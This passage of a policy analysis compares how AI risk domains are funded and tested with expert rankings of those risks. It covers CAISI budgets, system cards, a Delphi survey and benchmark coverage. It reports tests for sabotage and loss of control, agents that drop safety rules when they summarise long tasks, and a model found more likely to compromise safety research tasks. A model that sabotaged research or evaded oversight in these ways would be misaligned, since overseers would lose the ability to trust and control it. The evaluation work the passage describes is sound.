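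A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. It had not been introduced when Transformer described it in early July, and most Democrats objected to its limits on state AI laws. H.R. 9363 also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, and some members of Congress have discussed giving it to the Energy Department. Moving it there could affect which risks it tests more than a few million dollars would, because CAISI would then share a department with the NNSA's nuclear specialists.

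The appropriation matters more in the short term. In April a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged House leaders to raise funding for NIST and CAISI above the 2026 level. IFP was a signatory, so its cost estimate comes from an organisation that was also lobbying for more money. The House's proposal would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested, so an increase for CAISI would mean even deeper cuts elsewhere.

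The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), is dated 12 November. In the summary of its explanatory statement, the committee supports AI research at NIST in general terms.

Temporary funding expires on 11 December, and negotiators had not yet agreed on amounts, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Temporary funding normally keeps agencies at the previous year's level, which is about $10 million a year for CAISI, and prevents them from starting new programmes. The modernisation loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so unless some of it remains unspent, the centre has less money now than when Mythos Preview was released. If its budget is split in IFP's proportions, $10 million would leave about $850,000 a year for contracts,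 less than half the price of a large wet-lab trial.

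## How closely testing matches independent judgements of risk

Budgets, mandates and clearances influence what testers do, but this would matter less if most testing still went to the most serious risks. Checking whether it does requires a record of which tests people have run and a ranking of the risks by people who did not run those tests.

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the most demanding known test in each domain, whoever ran it.

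| Risk domain | Deepest known test | Who ran it | Are the results public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | Wet-lab trial with 153 novices | Active Site, with help from developers' staff | Yes |
| Chemical | Uplift trial with ten people, on novel agents | Anthropic | In summary |
| Nuclear | Red-teaming by specialists with clearances | NNSA, on Anthropic's models | No |
| Radiological | Red-teaming by ten experts without classified information | OpenAI | Yes |
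| Cyber | Long attacks on simulated networks, and working exploits for real software | UK AISI, Irregular and developers | Mostly, but not the US government's |
| Manipulation | Large experiment on AI persuasion | UK AISI | Yes |
| Loss of control | Simulated sabotage, and monitoring of models in real use | Developers and UK AISI | Mostly |
| Automated AI research | Research tasks, and staff experience of using the model | Anthropic, with a review by METR | In part |

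Some risks have been tested in depth but not regularly. Active Site's trial covered models from mid-2025. The only models publicly named in the NNSA's tests are Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's radiological results are from January 2025 and cover o3-mini, which newer models have long since surpassed. Developers test for cyber risks and loss of control much more regularly.

Recent system cards show the same imbalance. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for chemical, biological and cyber risks, influence campaigns, misbehaviour by the model and automated AI research. Its system card has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons. On automated research, the company checked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and found no such doubling. Only a developer has the data for that test, so outsiders such as METR can check the reasoning but can't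 repeat the measurement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later and covers biology and hacking in great detail. SecureBio tested Astra before launch, including a version that does not refuse requests. OpenAI also introduced three tests based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra had to predict how mutations change a human protein, how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, and how bacterial viruses evolve over 30 days. It fell short of OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all three. OpenAI found these thresholds hard to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 experts. For hacking, OpenAI used four public benchmarks and two of its own, along with tests by experts, including Irregular.

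Google DeepMind puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in one category. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists CBRN, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, plus exploratory work on misalignment. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses a single CBRN heading. A developer could test thoroughly for biological risks and barely for nuclear ones, and still truthfully report that it covers CBRN.

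xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) divides the company's tests differently, into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies and dual-use capabilities. Such differences make developers hard to compare. When Stelling and colleagues compared 12 developers' safety policies, only Google DeepMind's covered all four of the domains they looked for: hacking, CBRN, manipulation and automated AI research.

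### How experts and forecasters judge the risks

The broadest recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It was a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own answers.

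For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for six of the risks. The last column compares them with the tests described so far.

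| Risk | If practices stay the same | With practical, cost-effective safeguards | Do tests of models cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Yes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | Hardly |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Yes |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | Partly |

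Testers cover the first two risks, which fits the view that they choose what to test according to risk. They hardly cover concentration of power or competition, but it would be unfair to count these as neglected, because they depend on companies and governments, and no test of a single model could measure them well.

The survey groups biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological and autonomous weapons with cyberattacks, so it can't settle the most important comparisons, such as whether developers are right to test for biological risks more than nuclear ones. Its ranking is also imprecise, because the 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and false information (8.9% to 18.1%) overlap.

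Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. People who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% concentration of power and 22.1% disinformation and influence. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these choices but 20th by severity.

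The definition of catastrophe is also easier to meet in some domains than in others. A wave of cyberattacks could meet it by costing $100 billion without killing anyone, whereas a chemical attack would probably have to kill a great many people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms grouped at each level may not be equally bad.

Forecasts of narrower events are much lower. The yearly estimates from the earlier survey of 46 experts on AI and biological risk imply about a 1.5% chance of a large human-caused epidemic over five years, or 7% if models gained certain abilities. The Delphi figure of 21% is three to fourteen times as high, partly because it covers a wider category, which includes hacking and every other weapon, and uses a lower financial threshold.

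The rest may come from who answered. Research on forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Two earlier forecasting projects cited by Saeri and colleagues estimated probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. A difference that large can change which risks are worth testing. In the invented allocation example, dividing the value of nuclear testing by ten would move it from the second most valuable item to the least valuable.

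A third source gives no probabilities. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarise the scientific evidence with more than 100 other experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the content. Its three groups of risk, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* describes them, are:

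- malicious use, including manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
- malfunctions, including unreliable systems and loss of control;
- systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

Nuclear and radiological weapons do not appear in that summary. Their absence gives some support to developers who do little testing for these risks, but it is weaker evidence than a low risk rating would be.

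Biology is the domain with the deepest public test. Even there, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, experts found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk of biological and chemical weapons, because making them involves practical difficulties.

The three sources agree most closely that biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control are serious risks. They disagree widely about how likely a disaster is, and none individually ranks the eight domains in the coverage table.

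### What public benchmarks measure

Another way to study coverage is to count the questions in benchmarks, which are automated evaluations that many testers use to compare models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how closely well-known benchmarks match the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which leading developers had cited in their own reports. The code lists 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine tendencies, such as making things up. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by which of these capabilities and tendencies each one tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts' labels more closely than two other models did, so the researchers used it to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and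 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Finally, the researchers decided which labels were relevant to each of the code's four main risks, and added up the questions.

| Risk in the EU code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on persuasion and deception |
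| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation is misleading. Nearly all of it comes from questions on factual errors and social bias, which have little to do with whether a model can deliberately change someone's mind. The 642 questions on persuasion and deception make up 0.3% of the collection. The total also counts a question twice if it has two relevant labels.

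The figure for CBRN weapons also looks too high. More than half of it comes from a label for using abilities in harmful ways, which the model gave to 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Those are very hard academic questions, and few concern harmful behaviour, so the model probably misapplied the label.

The collection is lopsided because 115,700 of its questions come from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. That is the size of MMLU's whole published dataset, which includes about 100,000 extra training questions. Developers normally report results on its test set of about 14,000. Removing the extra questions would change the percentages a lot but would not add any questions on evading oversight.

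The choice of benchmarks limits the study more than these errors do. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio's tests, but they left those tests out of their count, along with coding benchmarks and confidential work by outside testers such as METR. Their result is good evidence that general-purpose benchmarks can't show whether a model is safe under the EU code, but it doesn't reliably show how much testing each risk gets, because developers use other tests for the most dangerous abilities.

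Question counts also don't measure depth. UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack would count as one item, the same as a multiple-choice question about passwords. And public benchmarks have good reason to include few detailed questions on weapons, since anyone could read them.

Later studies looked at benchmarks designed for safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 and found that most test for known harms using fixed triggers, such as a list of known jailbreaks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 40 benchmarks for AI agents. Nine of them mainly test what happens when several agents interact, which Prandi and colleagues had found no questions about. Specialised benchmarks therefore fill some gaps in the general ones, although all nine use closed environments with limited tools.

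None of the 40 benchmarks tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long task to save space. This should be cheap to check. A tester could give an agent a rule, make the task long enough to force a summary, and see whether the agent still follows the rule. Neither cost nor clearance explains why the benchmarks omit it. Researchers may not have thought of it until agents began to work for hours at a time.

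### Cases that separate the three views

Most domains fit more than one explanation of what gets tested. Hacking is a serious risk and is cheap to test on a computer, so we would expect plenty of tests whether risk or resources drove the choice. The most useful cases for telling the explanations apart are serious risks that are cheap to test but rarely tested, and expensive tests that somebody ran anyway.

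| Risk domain | Do independent judgements treat it as serious? | Is a useful test cheap? | Coverage | What fits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | Yes | Partly | Deep | Risk |
| Chemical | Yes, usually together with biological | Yes | Patchy | Resources: few ready-made tests |
| Nuclear | Not judged separately | No | Deep for one developer | Permission, or physical barriers |
| Radiological | Not judged separately | Yes | Light and out of date | Risk, if the likely damage is limited |
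| Cyber | Yes | Yes | Deep and frequent | Risk or resources |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Differs between developers | Developers' own judgements |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, for developers | Frequent | Risk or resources |
| Automated AI research | Only as part of a wider category | Yes, for developers | Frequent, mostly in-house | Risk or resources |

Manipulation is the clearest example of a serious risk that is cheap to test. Researchers can let people talk to a model online and measure whether their views change. Paying 2,000 participants $5 each would cost $10,000, less than the average cost of one participant in Active Site's trial. A manipulation study like this would need no laboratory, security clearance or weapons expert.

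Anthropic nevertheless tested Mythos 5.1's ability to run influence campaigns on simulated people. A version without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with the second tier of its manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were not human and because models now score too high for the test to be informative. A trial with real people could have addressed the first problem for very little money.

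OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of closely tracked risks, while Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation. Both companies can easily afford the tests and neither needs permission to run them, so the difference must come mainly from how they judge the risk or the usefulness of testing it. OpenAI's case for monitoring instead of testing is reasonable, since an experiment with single conversations reveals little about a covert campaign that lasts for months. But the limits of such experiments don't show how large the risk is.

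Developers' testing appears to follow their own judgements of risk more closely than independent judgements. They test in depth where the two agree, as they do on biology and hacking.

Anthropic ran no dedicated chemical weapons tests on Opus 5, which is harder to explain this way because the company applies the same thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. The best explanation is that suppliers had tests ready to run for biological weapons but not for chemical ones. This fits the view that resources affect which risks get tested, although the missing resource was an existing test more than money.

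Environmental harm, which is outside the eight domains, allows a similar comparison. Even with practical safeguards in place, Saeri and colleagues' experts gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe, as high as for weapons and cyberattacks. Developers could report their electricity use at little cost, but this reporting fell sharply after 2023. Cost and secrecy are poor explanations for the fall, and commercial incentives are a better one, unless developers think the experts are badly wrong, which is possible because catastrophe was loosely defined.

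Among the expensive tests, Active Site's trial fits well with the view that testing follows risk, because few people would have paid $1.9 million to study a danger they considered minor. It also fits the view that testing follows available resources, since the trial happened once funders were willing to pay for it.

Under a strict ranking by risk, the effort spent on the NNSA's tests of Claude might have gone to other risks, because nuclear material is so scarce. But the specialists and secure computers were already available, so the extra cost was probably much lower than it appears. Permission and existing partnerships explain why these tests happened for one developer and not for the others.

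Test coverage can grow quickly when a developer becomes worried about a risk, as happened with loss of control. OpenAI launched Astra less than two months after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. By then, it required new models to pass alignment tests before wide internal use. It also monitored Astra whenever the model used tools for customers, which OpenAI says took significant computing power. The risk view predicts this rapid response. The third view predicts a delay while people are trained or vetted, but OpenAI could use its own staff and computers, so the case is weak evidence about domains that depend on outsiders.

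Company policies also changed, but more slowly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections to their safety policies in 2025 on manipulation, misalignment or models copying themselves. Most policies still concentrate on CBRN weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour, and a minority include harms such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

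### When the tests shape the risk judgements

Comparing tests with risk judgements is less informative if the judgements come from the tests. For example, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It later confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Anyone who now ranks the risks will put hacking near the top partly because OpenAI tested it so heavily, and will then find that testing matches risk.

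Test results can also shape how experts judge biological risks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices with biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic relied on tests when it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Nobody has published comparable evidence on nuclear weapons, so an expert who reads only public documents has less reason to worry about them.

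Testing can lower risk estimates as well as raise them. Suppose that, for each of two domains, experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model gives serious help, and testers examine only the first. A perfect test would move the estimate for the first domain to either 0% or 100%, but the average over many such cases would still be 10%. The estimate for the second should stay at 10%. Forecasters did lower their estimate of outbreak risk after Active Site's trial.

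The bias comes from how people treat the untested domain. They may assume it is safe because they have heard no bad news. They may also keep using an old estimate while models improve, so only the regularly tested domain appears to become more dangerous. People then use the low estimate to justify leaving the other domain untested, and the estimate never gets corrected.

The timing slightly strengthens the case that the experts' judgements were independent of test results. Saeri and colleagues finished collecting answers in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The alarming cyber results of 2026 therefore can't have influenced the experts, who already rated weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks. But earlier tests could have influenced them, and that influence may have spread when the experts saw one another's answers.

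A better method would be to ask for risk estimates before a test, under each result it might produce. Active Site's forecasters did something close to this when they estimated the outbreak risk under a hypothetical result from a later trial. If experts did the same for all eight domains, testers could see where a result would change the most minds, including in untested domains. Experts could also separately rate the factors that tests of models do not affect, such as how many people want to carry out an attack, how hard the materials are to get, and how much damage would follow.

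### When secret testing looks like no testing

The coverage table includes only publicly disclosed tests, so it may understate how much testing is done. The gap is probably largest for nuclear weapons and hacking. CAISI's unpublished work could also cover chemical or biological risks. A secret programme seems least likely to add to the coverage of manipulation, because those tests need no state secrets.

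Published documents don't show whether the NNSA has quietly tested every leading model or only Claude, and the answer affects the choice between the views. If it has tested them all, clearances have limited publication much more than testing, and the third view loses its best example. If it has tested only Claude, a lack of permission remains a good explanation for why the other models weren't tested.

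Radiological weapons provide a partial check, because secrecy is less likely to explain the lack of recent results on them. More likely, developers have not updated their tests, although a government agency may have tested radiological and nuclear risks together.

Outsiders can't always check published results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results because those results depend on private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula also compared system cards from OpenAI and Google and found similar problems.

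They also found a serious but easy-to-miss result from UK AISI, which had measured Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The public column of the coverage table would still count the result as published.

Developers can report unclassified tests more fully. Google DeepMind, for example, publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards, according to its *Frontier Safety*. For classified tests, an agency could publish just the model, the domain, the date and the kind of test, which is roughly what Anthropic and the NNSA have disclosed about Claude.
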